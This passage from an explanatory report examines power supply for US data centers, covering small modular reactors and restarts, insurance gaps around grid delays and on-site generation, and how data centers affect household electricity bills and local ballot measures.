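Rules that put new plants on the grid also change Howden's calculation, because power from those plants counts as grid capacity and does not add to the 110 GW of off-grid power. If data center demand grew by 89 GW by 2030, as Howden's 19% rate implies, and data center owners matched that increase with new grid plants on top of the usual 2% growth, the grid would expand by about 3.2% a year.

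## Nuclear reactors for data centers

Nuclear reactors could give data centers steady power without the emissions of a gas plant or the need for a pipeline, but very few new ones will start operating by 2030. TechRadar mentioned reactors in the headline and summary of its article on Howden's figures, but neither attributes a reactor forecast to Howden.

Two days later the same site reported that no small modular reactor was operating commercially in the United States (Udinmwen 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*).

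### How small reactors differ from conventional ones

A conventional US reactor produces about 1 GW, and crews build most of it on site. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 MW, and its developer plans to make most of the parts in a factory. Both kinds split uranium atoms to make heat, which usually boils water to drive a steam turbine.

Some small designs are similar to existing reactors. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 is a 300 MW boiling-water reactor in which water circulates without pumps. X-energy's 80 MW Xe-100 is less conventional. Helium cools its core of more than 200,000 graphite pebbles, each containing about 18,000 coated grains of uranium, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

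The coating holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that this should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional plant. That would make it much easier to put a reactor next to a data center.

### Why steady output suits data centers

US reactors produce over 90% of their maximum output in an average year. A 1 GW reactor therefore generates about 8 TWh, enough for the 7 TWh that a 1 GW campus would use at 80% load. Most of a reactor's cost is construction, and fuel is cheap, so the owner wants to sell as much electricity as possible at all hours, and a data center is one of the few customers that will buy it overnight.

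Reactors are less well suited to a campus with no grid connection. A single large reactor would leave it without power for several weeks at each refueling. Small units reduce that problem, but the campus would need thirteen Xe-100s to reach 1 GW. If each were available 95% of the time and failures were unrelated, it would need three more to keep shortages to about 60 hours a year. Reactors also can't follow the rapid swings in power demand from AI training, so the campus would still need batteries.

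### Why the first units cost the most

Small reactors start at a cost disadvantage. A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost is proportional to its size raised to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a 300 MW reactor costs 49% as much as a 1,000 MW reactor but produces 30% as much power, so it costs 62% more per kilowatt.

Developers expect factory production to close the gap, as workers get faster and suppliers spread the cost of their tooling over more orders. If cost falls by a fixed fraction r each time the number of units built doubles, then:

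cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

If r is 10%, the small reactor would match the large one at about the 24th unit; if r is 15%, it would at about the eighth. US buyers are also dividing their orders among several designs. If eight reactors were split evenly among four designs, each developer would get practice building only two.

The first units of new reactor designs have a poor record. Georgia's Vogtle expansion, two large reactors of a design new to the United States, finished about seven years late and cost about $35 billion, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. In 2023, the developer NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled what would have been the first US small reactor plant after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion for 462 MW. China's pebble-bed plant at Shidaowan, the operating plant most similar to the Xe-100, took eleven years from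 the start of construction to commercial operation.

Ontario estimates that the first of its four BWRX-300 reactors, now under construction, will cost C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for shared facilities. It hopes to build the other three for less, at an average of C$4.4 billion each. The whole project would cost about US$12,500 per kilowatt.

If a reactor costs $13,000 per kilowatt to build and is financed at 8% over 40 years, construction would add about $135 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Fuel and operation might bring the total to $165, similar to S&P Global's estimate for on-site gas. A data center owner who urgently needs power might pay that, so delivery time is probably a bigger obstacle than price.

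### What technology companies have agreed to

A binding purchase obliges the buyer to pay for the power a plant delivers. An investment buys a stake in the developer but no electricity. An option lets the buyer take power later but doesn't oblige it to. Headlines tend to present these three kinds of deal as equivalent.

As part of its arrangement with X-energy, Amazon bought a stake in the company and is funding early work on Cascade, a plant that the public utility Energy Northwest plans to build in Washington State. Amazon has the right to buy power from the first four reactors, which total 320 MW. X-energy (2026) describes an option to bring more than 5 GW of projects online by 2039, not the "5GW purchase deal" mentioned in Udinmwen's summary.

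| Buyer | Developer | Capacity | Money committed | Licensing stage | Promised first power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos Power | 50 MW first plant; up to 500 MW by 2035 | Undisclosed | Construction permit issued 2024 | 2030 |
| Amazon | X-energy | 320 MW first phase; option on over 5 GW | Led a funding round of about $500 million; also pays for development | Application due in first half of 2027 | No date disclosed |
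| Meta | TerraPower | 690 MW; rights to 2.1 GW more | Undisclosed development funding | No construction permit for Meta's units | 2032 |
| Meta | Oklo | Up to 1.2 GW | Undisclosed advance payment | No construction permit | 2030 |

Google's first plant, Kairos's Hermes 2, is the smallest but has the firmest commitment from a buyer. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, has agreed to buy electricity from it, and Google will receive the credits for its clean power. Kairos is still preparing to build the plant. In September 2026, World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026) described trials of the plant's concrete shielding and remote maintenance equipment.

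Meta announced both of its small reactor deals in January 2026. Its money helps the developers get started, but most of the capacity depends on later decisions. Amazon's commitment is similarly uncertain. Voltgrid News reports that X-energy, in its latest quarterly filing, described the Washington project and another with the utility AEP as preliminary and dependent on Amazon's funding. A change in Amazon's priorities could stall both.

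### Restarts and power from operating reactors

Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one because the building, the turbine and usually the grid connection already exist. The owner still has to inspect or replace worn equipment, hire and train operators, buy fuel and get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Technology companies have signed long-term agreements to buy power from two closed nuclear plants that their owners plan to restart. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, for 20 years. Its owner, Constellation, has moved the planned restart from 2028 to 2027. Google signed a 25-year agreement in 2025 for most of the power from Iowa's 615 MW Duane Arnold plant, which NextEra Energy aims to restart in early 2029.

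The NRC returned the 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan to operating status in August 2025, and fuel arrived that October, but the plant's owner, Holtec, missed its goal of restarting it by the end of the year. Palisades has contracts with rural electric cooperatives, not a data center company.

Contracts with operating reactors can provide power even sooner. Meta will buy the 1.1 GW output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027, and has also contracted for about 2.2 GW from two Ohio plants. Amazon has a contract for 1.9 GW from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. These deals total about 5.2 GW but add almost nothing to supply, because the reactors were already serving the grid. They can, however, keep a plant from closing, which was a risk at Clinton.

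### The steps to first power

A developer needs the NRC to approve both the reactor's design and its site. The developer can seek these approvals in advance or when it applies for a construction permit. TVA got an early permit for its Clinch River site in Tennessee in 2019 and chose the BWRX-300 reactor in 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society news article *TVA files for Clinch River SMR construction permit*. Rowe (2026) reported in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* that the NRC issued the construction permit on September 29, 2026.

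That permit lets TVA build the reactor but not run it. Under this route, TVA must apply separately for an operating license. Utility Dive reported that the review can take up to 36 months, though it can overlap with construction. TVA's target for first power was December 2032, 13 years after the site permit.

The NRC issued two other construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. In March it approved TerraPower's 345 MW reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, its first approval of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, according to ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). TerraPower is already building it. In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a Texas plant with four Xe-100 reactors. Long Mott will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical site and send spare electricity to the grid, according to gHale's *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility* (2026). It is therefore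 not a data center project.

Fuel is a separate constraint. Today's large reactors and the BWRX-300 use uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. The Xe-100 needs up to 15.5%, and the Kairos and TerraPower designs also need well above 5%. Little of this more enriched fuel, known as HALEU, is available anywhere. TerraPower delayed Kemmerer by at least two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut it off from the only commercial supplier.

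X-energy has since signed long-term enrichment agreements with two US companies, Centrus and General Matter. Its own fuel factory in Tennessee will be able to supply the first 11 Xe-100s, according to Voltgrid News, but Long Mott's four reactors and a full twelve-reactor Cascade plant would need fuel for 16. The French company Orano plans a large enrichment plant nearby, but it won't supply HALEU soon. Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) reports that the plant's design stops at 10% enrichment, HALEU would need a later, separate facility, and the NRC's target for finishing its review has slipped to June 2027.

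After construction, operators load the fuel, start a controlled chain reaction and raise the power in stages, stopping to test at each one. This took about nine months at Vogtle's first new reactor.

Cascade cannot complete these steps in time to produce power by 2030. If Energy Northwest applies in the first half of 2027 and the NRC takes 18 months, the permit would arrive in the second half of 2028. If construction then took four years, which would be quick for a first plant, and testing took nine months, the plant would first produce power in 2033.

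### Can developers go faster?

Developers have good evidence that licensing is speeding up. In August 2026, X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, expected a decision on the Long Mott permit in the first half of 2027, according to ANS's *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026). The decision came earlier, in November 2026. Sell argues that later projects can reuse the same approach, and the NRC should need less time to review a design it already knows.

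Long Mott is also getting about $2.15 billion in federal funding, and X-energy announced the first order for steam generator components in November. TerraPower has an agreement with the South Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction covering up to eight reactors, with guarantees on completion, price and performance. Such guarantees protect a buyer only while the contractor can afford to honor them. For example, Westinghouse, which had taken on fixed-price obligations at Vogtle, filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

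Castilho (2026), in *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes*, reports that some experts wonder whether small reactors are mostly benefiting from a publicity push. Long Mott, the reactor project X-energy and Dow are planning in Texas, is a strong example of why. In 2023, Dow expected construction to begin in 2026 and finish by the end of the decade, according to ANS's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. Dow now expects startup in the early 2030s and has not decided whether to build. A spokesperson said in 2025 that the final decision would not come before 2028, according to ANS's *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026).

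The early permit therefore saved months on a project that was already years behind schedule. Faster reviews will matter more for the fifth or tenth plant of a design, when the engineering is complete and suppliers are ready. Those plants will come in the 2030s, which fits Bean's view that gas, solar and batteries will meet growth in the near term and small reactors may contribute later.

### What could run by the end of 2030

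An optimistic count assumes that all three restarts succeed and that the first new reactors meet their owners' targets:

| Plant | Capacity | Main customer |
|---|---|---|
| Crane restart | 835 MW | Microsoft |
| Palisades restart | 800 MW | Rural cooperatives |
| Duane Arnold restart | 615 MW | Google |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer | 345 MW | Utility customers |
| Oklo, first Ohio reactor | 75 MW | Meta |
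| Kairos, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | TVA, with credits to Google |
| Total | 2,720 MW | |

The total is about 2.5% of the 110 GW in Howden's scenario. Only 470 MW of it would come from new reactors, and a one-year delay at Kemmerer would remove most of that 470 MW. The plants with agreements involving technology companies add up to about 1.6 GW.

Even this overstates how much nuclear power would help in Howden's scenario, because all six plants are meant to deliver their electricity through the public grid and so would add nothing to the off-grid total.

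## Why an insurance broker studies data center power

Howden earns money when companies buy insurance through it, so any change in what data center owners need to insure is a business opportunity. A campus that waits years for a grid connection, or builds its own power plant, needs different cover from one that can connect right away.

### How a broker earns money

An insurance broker works for the buyer. It advises on what to cover, asks insurers for prices, negotiates the policy wording and helps the client with claims. Insurers pay the losses, and the broker earns either a commission (a percentage of the premium, the price of the policy) or a fee agreed with the client.

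If a campus owner pays a $20 million premium and the commission is 10%, the broker earns $2 million whether or not the site suffers a loss. It earns more if the client buys more cover. A flat fee weakens the link between cover and earnings, but the broker still benefits when clients think their risks are complicated enough to need advice.

### Why lenders require insurance

Suppose a developer borrows $15 billion to build a $20 billion campus. If a fire destroys the buildings before they open, the developer has no income to repay the loan and the lender has little left to seize. Lenders therefore make insurance a condition of the loan and usually require insurers to pay them first after a major loss. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026), from the research arm of a company that insures other insurers, calls insurance "often a prerequisite for financing" infrastructure and industrial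 projects.

As data center projects have grown, private lenders have increasingly expected insurance for a project's full value, whereas insurers once capped what they could lose. Claims Journal (2026) quoted Kelly Kinzer, head of construction and surety at the insurer Zurich, as saying that the average data center project in its portfolio had grown from $150 million to $3 billion in five years. Kinzer said there was "not enough insurance capacity" to meet the lenders' demand, meaning that insurers together were not willing to sell that much cover on one site.

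A shortage of insurance can limit how much a developer can borrow. In *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, an S&P Global Ratings commentary, Delpuech (2026) warns that lenders may face this constraint and could shift toward assets that owners can credibly restore after a loss. The largest technology companies depend less on insurance because they can pay for many losses themselves.

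### What Howden sells

Howden advertises policy limits (the most a policy will pay) of $5 billion, but the money would come from the insurers it brings together. The two largest programs it describes are much smaller, at $1.6 billion for a site in the southern United States and $1.5 billion for one in England. Howden also notes that its staff may have gained some of the listed experience at other employers.

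Howden placed $50 billion of specialty premiums in 2025, across all kinds of business. It says its brokers oversee 275 GW of power generation and storage worldwide, more than four times what US data centers drew from the grid that year. Stuart Adam, who spoke for Howden about the September findings on storms and war, has led insurance strategy for NextEra Energy and for Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia.

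Howden therefore has clients on both sides of the problem it analyzed. It sells cover for construction, project delays, cyberattacks, pollution and broken service guarantees. It also promises developers that its advice will "boost bankability", or make lenders more willing to fund them. A data center campus with its own gas plant needs insurance for both, so a shift to on-site power would give Howden more to sell on each site.

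### The size of the market

In April 2026, S&P Global Ratings estimated that data centers would generate $10 billion in new premiums that year, twice what the global aviation insurance market collects, Insurance Times (2026) reported. Delpuech specifies that this is for hyperscale sites. The broker Aon expects $134 billion from data centers of all kinds over five years, according to Royal Gazette's *Data centres flagged as $134bn reinsurance growth opportunity, Aon says*. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) has annual premiums reaching $24.2 billion by 2030. These and two other estimates cover different periods and kinds of business:

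| Estimate from | Premiums | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings | $10 billion | 2026 only | New premiums from hyperscale data centers |
| Swiss Re | $24.2 billion | 2030 only | All data centers worldwide |
| Aon | $134 billion | 2026–2030 total | All data centers worldwide |
| Swiss Re Institute | $91 billion | 2026–2030 total | AI data centers worldwide, without cyber insurance |
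| Howden | $26 billion | 2024–2030 total | Data centers, by a more conservative method |

Swiss Re took its $24.2 billion from Aon's January report, so the two figures are not independent. They are also hard to reconcile. If premiums grew at a steady rate from Aon's $10.6 billion in 2026 to $24.2 billion in 2030, they would total about $84 billion over the five years. Swiss Re Institute attributes a total of about $85 billion to Aon, close to that sum but far below $134 billion. The larger figure probably includes more kinds of cover or more projects.

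If brokers earned 10% of Swiss Re Institute's $91 billion, the middle of the range, they would together make about $9 billion over five years. Property insurance, which includes cover for lost income once a site is running, accounts for $49 billion of the $91 billion.

### A finished building that waits for the grid

Delay-in-start-up cover pays for lost income, or for loan payments that fall due, when a project opens late. Developers buy it with the policy that insures the site during construction, and it normally pays only if physical damage covered by that policy causes the delay.

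If a tornado destroys the 1 GW campus's main transformer just before opening, the construction policy pays for a new one. After a waiting period, often one to three months, the delay cover pays for lost income until the campus opens or the cover reaches its time limit. Large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to be delivered, so cover limited to 18 months would run out almost a year before the replacement arrived.

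The delay cover pays nothing if the transformer is intact but the utility hasn't finished the line. The wait for a connection, up to 72 months in press accounts of Howden's analysis, is therefore mostly uninsured. Insurers have good reason to avoid covering it, since they sell protection against uncertain events and a developer whose utility has promised power in 2031 already knows about the delay. A policy for that wait would mainly attract the developers most certain to claim.

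Developers have to handle this risk in other ways. They can write leases so that a late connection doesn't put them in breach, or pay for temporary power. Marsh's *Powering the data surge* describes the choice as delaying the launch or finding another power source, both of which bring costs and operational risks.

Shortages still affect insurers, because claims grow when damaged parts take longer to replace. Shortages also encourage developers to buy equipment early and store it, which creates another gap in coverage. Gallagher, another large broker, says construction policies on major projects may cover only $10 million to $20 million of equipment stored off-site. One of its clients had $130 million of equipment in storage and needed to amend its policy.

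In *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*, a lawyer's advice to companies that buy insurance, Wilde (2026) says developers often negotiate delay cover as an afterthought. That is risky for a campus that could earn $10 billion a year, because it would lose more than $800 million in revenue for each month of delay, though it would save some running costs.

### A turbine failure that stops the computers

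Once the campus is operating, property insurance and equipment breakdown insurance pay to repair a turbine that suddenly breaks. Business interruption insurance covers the income the owner loses during the repair, but normally only if insured property was physically damaged.

Suppose the 1 GW campus runs on twelve 100 MW turbines, and one breaks and starts a fire, leaving four out of service. The campus has 800 MW left, so it has to shut down a fifth of its computing. If the campus brings in $10 billion a year, the owner loses about $5.5 million in revenue a day, or nearly $500 million over a 90-day repair. If the policy has a 30-day waiting period, the owner bears about $165 million of that loss. The insurer would pay less than the rest, because business interruption insurance covers lost profit and continuing costs, minus any expenses the owner saves.

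The owner might receive even less, depending on what caused the failure. Policies usually exclude gradual wear, and Malik reported that AI computing's rapid load swings wear out generators and batteries. An owner and an insurer could easily disagree about whether a shaft cracked by accident or from months of strain. If the gas supply fails or a software fault shuts down an undamaged turbine, ordinary breakdown cover may not apply.

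When another company owns the gas plant, as Williams does at Meta's site in Ohio, damage to the plant is damage to a supplier's property. The data center then needs contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost because of damage at a supplier or customer. Wilde warns that this cover often has a much lower limit than the main policy, or restrictive conditions on when it pays.

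A data center can also keep losing income after it is repaired, if customers moved their computing elsewhere during the outage and don't return. Standard business interruption cover stops paying around the time the site is restored. According to Reinsurance News, the broker Lockton finds that interruption costs at data centers often exceed the cost of physical damage, even after minor incidents.

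### A grid outage that damages nothing at the site

A data center's computers stop if a grid outage outlasts the generator fuel or the generators fail to start, even when nothing on the campus is damaged. *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an undamaged facility can still lose days of operations.

Ordinary business interruption cover would not pay for this outage. If a storm destroyed the utility's substation, the owner might be able to claim under contingent cover or an extension for failed utility service, because there was insured damage, even though it wasn't to the owner's property. But these coverages usually have low limits, and some exclude damage to power lines.

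If the grid operator cuts power because supplies are short, as PJM received permission to do in May 2026, there may be no physical damage. Only non-damage business interruption cover would then pay for lost income. The policy has to list the event, such as a failure of the public power supply, and usually requires the outage to last for a minimum time. Even this cover might not pay if the data center has a flexible connection, because the owner has agreed to power cuts in advance.

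Such a policy can pay a fixed amount when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. For example, it might pay $5 million for each full day without grid power after the first two. Howden lists this type of policy, called parametric insurance, among its data center products. The owner doesn't have to prove damage and can get paid quickly, but the payment may be much more or less than the actual loss.

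Swiss Re Institute finds little capacity for either non-damage or contingent business interruption cover, because one failure can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of cover to each of 20 campuses. If each has an independent 1% chance of a major fire every year, the insurer pays an average of $20 million a year, and the chance of more than three fires in one year is below 1 in 20,000. If all 20 campuses instead share a 1% annual chance of losing power together, the average is still $20 million, but about once a century on average the insurer pays $2 billion in a single year. It has to hold far more capital to cover that loss and charge customers for holding it.

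Power problems are too common for owners to ignore the gap. Swiss Re cites an Uptime Institute survey in which power accounted for 45% of data center outages, although that figure includes failures of a site's own electrical equipment. Wood (2026) reports in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* that three financial regulators have responded to the risk of data center outages in different ways, and that none has addressed who pays.

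### Why on-site power is hard to insure

Insurers have covered gas plants and data centers for decades, but usually through separate teams and policies. The power plant teams know how turbines fail, how long repairs take and what happens when fuel runs short, while the data center teams know about cooling, server fires and uptime guarantees to customers. Gallagher says that putting both on one site, especially at high values, creates "significant challenges for the market".

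Brown & Brown, an insurance broker, writes that on-site generation turns data center power providers into "quasi-utilities" with the risks of an electric company. Its analysis, as reported by Captive International, is that data center insurers may lack the expertise or willingness to cover power plants, while energy insurers aren't always set up for huge computing sites. A developer that generates power on site may therefore have to combine policies from several markets, and can face higher prices, stricter terms and less cover for damage and lost income than at a grid-connected site.

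Lisay reported that Howden's findings on power constraints also point to coverage gaps. Such gaps can easily arise when the gas plant and the data center are insured under separate policies. If a fault starts in the switchgear between the plant and the computers, the energy insurer and the property insurer might each argue that the other should cover it. The owner could wait months for payment even if one of them clearly has to pay.

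A single fault can also spread. Gallagher warns that combining grid power, on-site generation and batteries makes cascading failures more likely, even though it protects against some outages, and that one failure in a substation or switch room can disable much of a site. In September 2025, a backup battery failed during maintenance at a South Korean government data center. The resulting explosion and fire disrupted 647 government services, according to Swiss Re. In a 15-year study by the insurer FM, fires caused only 10.9% of data center losses but 42.3% of the cost.

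Having so much money in one place makes all of this harder. S&P Global Ratings estimates that a hyperscale campus can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, and Swiss Re Institute values some AI campuses at up to $50 billion, including their chips. Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* reports that FM has arranged to offer limits of up to $5 billion, far more than it usually writes. That would cover only a sixth of a $30 billion site. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may be uninsured.

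Separate policies can also hide how much one insurer stands to lose. Swiss Re notes that owners sometimes insure the buildings, equipment and power plant through different programs. An insurer that covers $200 million of the buildings, $150 million of the equipment and $100 million of the power plant could lose $450 million in one explosion, and may not have added up the three amounts beforehand.

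On-site power is still insurable. Brown & Brown finds that insurers are competing harder for property business across the wider energy market, and that owners with good engineering and maintenance are getting better prices and broader cover. For a site with its own power, insurers look closely at spare equipment, fuel supplies, fire protection around batteries and the operator's experience. Hiring an established power company to run the plant would help with experience, but its ownership or contract terms could create the contingent-cover problem described above.

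### How much weight Howden's analysis deserves

Howden benefits if its clients see more risk. A report that describes data center power demand outgrowing the grid and identifies gaps in insurance coverage gives those clients a reason to call a broker. Brown & Brown and Gallagher have the same incentive, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

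But Howden didn't always choose the most alarming or lucrative numbers. It called its off-grid scenario unlikely, and its $26 billion estimate of data center premiums is the lowest of the multiyear totals in the table, even though it covers two more years than the others. Its growth rates also draw on outside data, so others can check them and find flaws such as the 19% figure's narrow coverage of older data centers.

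Brokers also have information that most energy analysts don't, because they read the contracts that set out who bears the cost of a late connection, learn what lenders demand, and handle claims that clients rarely discuss in public. This makes Howden a good source on which power failures insurance covers, but a much weaker one on how fast the grid will grow, since the Energy Information Administration, grid operators and specialist forecasters have better information about that.

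There is evidence for the insurance gaps beyond what brokers say. Wilde advises policyholders to check for many of the same problems, and the requirement for physical damage is written into the policies. It is less certain how often the gaps will lead to large losses, because few of the newest campuses have operated for long.

In July 2026, Willis, another broker, warned that many firms may be buying cover "beyond their actual exposure", according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). Willis said insurers could now provide up to $15 billion of cover for a large data center, and advised owners to model their likely losses before choosing a limit. Willis sells that kind of advice, but a broker that earns commissions has little to gain from telling clients to buy less.

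Willis and Kinzer measure the need for insurance differently, so Willis's view can be consistent with Kinzer's complaint a month earlier that there wasn't enough. Suppose a $20 billion campus has ten equally valuable buildings, spaced so that a fire would destroy only one. A fire would cost $2 billion, and a tornado that hit three buildings would cost $6 billion. The owner could reasonably buy $7 billion of cover. A lender that insists on the full $20 billion would find $15 billion too little, even though the chance of losing every building at once is tiny.

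Swiss Re agrees that lenders demand limits far above the probable maximum loss. It also warns that a tornado can damage several buildings, so an estimate based on losing one may be too low. Willis's advice is sound only if the owner models such events properly, including a failure of the substation or power plant that all ten buildings share. A higher limit for physical damage also doesn't help an owner whose site is intact but has no electricity, since that owner could have $15 billion of cover and no valid claim.

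## Public opposition and who pays for the grid

Insurance covers losses to a data center's owner, but other customers can end up paying some of the cost of powering the site through their electricity bills. Howden's reported findings don't deal with those bills. The price estimates that Arshad set beside Howden's growth rates come from university researchers.

### Three ways a data center can raise bills

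In most US wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region uses 19 GW, and the last plant it needs charges $40 per megawatt-hour. A new 1 GW campus then brings into use an older plant that charges $60. The campus pays $60,000 for an hour's electricity, but the other customers' electricity for that hour costs $380,000 more than before. If a cheap plant had been idle, the price would hardly have changed.

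Some regions also pay plant owners to be available when supplies are tightest. PJM does this through auctions based on forecasts of demand. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one auction and to $16.1 billion in the next, held in summer 2025, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Live in the Future's *Data Centers Drove 63% of the Largest Electricity Price Spike*, a blog post, puts the price increase at $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day. For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at the peak, that is a rise from about $21 to $240 a year. PJM's market monitor attributes 63% of the price increase to forecasts of data center demand.

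Because the auctions rely on forecasts, a speculative project can raise bills even if nobody builds it. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that such market rules are the real problem, since similar growth has raised prices more in some places than in others. The rules matter a great deal, but new demand in a region without spare power plants would cost someone money under any rules.

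New lines and substations affect bills more slowly because utilities spend the money up front and recover it from customers over decades. A data center campus usually pays for its own substation, but upgrades farther out on the network serve many customers, and states divide that cost differently. Brookings notes that utilities and data centers often keep their contracts confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how the cost is divided.

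*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas with all 371 announced data center projects, totaling 38.9 GW, running by 2030. In the main case, residential electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which adds $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's, so a shortage of power plants raises its wholesale prices.

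Developers will probably not finish every announced project. In the model, if they build only three-quarters of the load, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 cents to 0.76. Cutting the load further, to one-quarter, lowers it only to 0.67.

Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers reduces the total increase to 0.92 cents, mainly by lowering wholesale prices. Location also affects the size of power shortages. Without new infrastructure, an extra 5 GW of demand in Houston would leave customers about 35 gigawatt-hours short over the season, compared with 18,700 at Childress, a remote site with weak transmission links.

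The increase rises to 1.87 cents if data centers don't share transmission costs. This could happen because Texas divides those costs according to how much power customers draw in the peak hours of the summer months. A campus that runs on its own generators in those hours helps the grid, but it also avoids much of the charge for lines it uses the rest of the year.

### How a data center can lower bills

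Most of a utility's spending on poles, wires and existing plants stays the same however much electricity it sells. A large, steady customer can therefore lower everyone else's bills if it pays more than it adds in costs.

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year and spends an extra $200 million a year to serve the 1 GW campus, which uses 7 TWh. The effect on other customers depends on what the campus pays beyond the cost of the electricity itself:

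| Campus pays | Total per year | Other customers together | Household using 12 megawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 per megawatt-hour | $280 million | Save $80 million | Saves $96 |
| $20 per megawatt-hour | $140 million | Pay $60 million more | Pays $72 more |
| Nothing, because it never opens | $0 | Pay $200 million more | Pays $240 more |

In July, Fortune (2026) reported on the danger in the last row. It said that building for demand that "doesn't show up" could raise prices in a way that data centers had not before.

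A data center is most likely to lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare plants and lines and the data center pays a full rate. Where supply is tight, as in PJM, higher wholesale and capacity prices tend to outweigh the savings. A data center could therefore lower bills when it opens and raise them five years later, after demand from its neighbors has used up the spare capacity.

### What the price studies found

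Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated in *Nature Energy* that data centers raised local wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and close to 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth, Arshad reported. Wholesale prices make up about 30% to 50% of a household bill, so if utilities passed on the whole increase, bills would rise by roughly 6% to 10% in the Bay Area and 5% to 8% around Dallas.

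Feng and You found that data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth across four grids in 2025. The costs fell hardest on lower-income and rural households.

The price effects are for two places where data centers cluster, so they don't describe the country as a whole. They are also estimates, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without data centers. The 38% depends on which costs the researchers assigned to data centers, since a new line also serves other customers. If the $8.25 billion includes equipment that will last for decades, later payments could close part of the gap.

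Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine reached a much milder conclusion in a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They examined 385 data centers and 42 utilities, and compared actual prices with an estimate of what prices would have been without the capacity added from 2020 to 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reported that the additions raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total residential increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40, about 15% of the total industrial increase. The researchers found that sites renting space to other businesses raised prices, but found no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own data centers. Netessine did part-time research for Amazon as an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though the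 team received no research funding from the companies it discussed.

Other national studies also found small effects. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on two of them. MIT researchers found that data centers raised average residential electricity prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that a doubling of data center capacity between 2019 and 2024 lowered residential electricity prices by 4%.

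These results are more compatible with the Cornell study than they seem. They average over places with and without spare capacity, and they measure what households paid, which follows wholesale prices with a delay. Two of the three end in 2024, before PJM's first big increase in capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The three results are good evidence that data centers caused little of the national rise in bills through 2024. A literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points instead to storm recovery, grid strengthening, fuel prices and regulation as causes.

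The past is a weak guide to 2030, though, because data centers now add far more demand each year. Researchers at NC State (2026) project that growing demand will raise electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally, and by as much as 57% in some places. That wide range reflects how little anyone knows about where developers will build.

### What the 41 ballot measures asked

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. News reports said data centers lost 40 of them, but the measures varied widely. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Piqua and three other communities approved complete bans. In Illinois, some communities backed a moratorium (a temporary halt) or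 other restrictions, and others voted against data centers in advisory questions, which don't bind officials.

A few measures were narrower. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. The Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for projects costing more than $450 million. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows that it covers only one site, a former General Motors property in Janesville.

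The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg headline that described one town as voting "in favor of data centers", which overstates the Harwood result because voters there only declined to add reviews.

The 40 losses show strong opposition in those communities, but they are not a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. None of the measures that Trapnell describes was about who should pay for the grid, so the results can't show how much electricity bills influenced the vote.

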